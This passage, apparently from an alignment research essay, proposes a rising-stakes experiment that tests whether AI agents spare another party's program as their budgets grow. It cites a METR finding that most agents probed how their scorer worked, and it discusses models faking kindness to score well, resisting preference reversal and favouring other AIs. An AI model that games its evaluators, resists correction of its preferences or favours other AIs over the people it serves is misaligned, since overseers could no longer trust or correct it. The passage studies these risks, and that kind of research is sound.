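These systems control very little. A model that gives away half of an imaginary $100 has not had to choose between a person's life and a galaxy. Yudkowsky's reason for distrusting apparent modesty also applies to apparent generosity.

Companies also train models to seem considerate. We would therefore expect kind answers both from a model that cares about people and from one that has learned that kind answers score well. The July incident makes the second possibility hard to dismiss, since nearly all of the 100 agents METR classified showed interest in how their scorer worked. An agent that studies the scorer of a hacking test could also work out what a test of generosity rewards.

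Bad behaviour can also be misleading, because an agent's actions are weaker evidence of its concern for real people if it believed the people affected were imaginary. AISI is not sure when its agents understood that their actions affected real people, or how far they thought they were in a fictional exercise.

A model's preferences may also change when it has more time to think. Even reasoning within a single answer greatly changed how consistent the GPT-5.4 models were, and Habryka and Soares expect a superintelligence to reconsider what it cares about far more deeply. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* disliked the idea of having their preferences reversed, but they might not be able to prevent it or notice a gradual change.

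### An experiment with rising stakes

Greenblatt's argument requires an AI that gives in proportion to its wealth, so a better experiment would test whether an agent gives more as it gets richer. Researchers could give an agent a budget of computing credits that improve its result on a task. Someone else's program would be running on the same machines, and the agent could stop it to gain more credits. The program's owner could not reward the agent, and the scorer would see only the task result. The researchers could then vary the budget and the share of it that the agent would give up by leaving the program alone.

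Suppose researchers tested four agents. The first values the program at five credits, however rich the agent is. The second will spend up to 2 percent of its budget on the program. The third has no use for more than 1,000 credits, and until it has that many, it values the program at less than one credit. The fourth follows a rule against stopping other people's programs.

| Budget | Cost of sparing the program | Fixed value | Fixed share | Limited needs | Rule |
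|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 credits | 1 credit | Spares | Spares | Stops | Spares |
| 10,000 credits | 100 credits | Stops | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| 10,000 credits | 5,000 credits | Stops | Stops | Spares | Spares |

An ordinary dictator game with one small sum could not distinguish the first, second and fourth agents, because all three are generous when the cost is low.

If the agent could choose how much to give, researchers could also measure how its giving grows. Let *B* be its budget and *h* the amount it gives, and suppose that

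*h* = *aB*ᵝ,

where *a* is a constant. If *β* is 1, the agent gives a fixed share. If *β* is 0, it gives the same amount however rich it becomes. An agent that gave 1 percent of a small budget would give only a trillionth of a budget 10²⁰ times as large if *β* were 0.5, but it would still give a ten-thousandth if *β* were 0.9. To give at least a billionth, it would need a *β* of at least 0.65. So the share could shrink considerably as the AI grew richer and still be enough, provided that the same pattern held over twenty orders of magnitude. No experiment could check that directly.

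Weak evidence suggests that models may value quantities in a way that favours fixed shares. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility models assign to having *N* units of something often fits a logarithmic curve very well. An agent that added up such utilities would spend in fixed shares, as in the earlier formula with logarithms. But the curve may only show that a model is as confident in choosing 100 lives over 10 as in choosing 1,000 over 100. Gambles would be a better test. An agent with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving either 1 or 100, whereas an agent that valued every life equally would take the gamble, which saves 50.5 people on average.

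The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different model sizes, wording, and amounts of time to reason. They could also make the program's owner another AI instead of a person, since present models may favour other AIs. To test Soares's objection, they could let the agent replace the program with an altered version that it preferred. An agent that always reserved 2 percent of its budget but spent it on the altered version would pass a test of fixed shares while letting down the program's owner.
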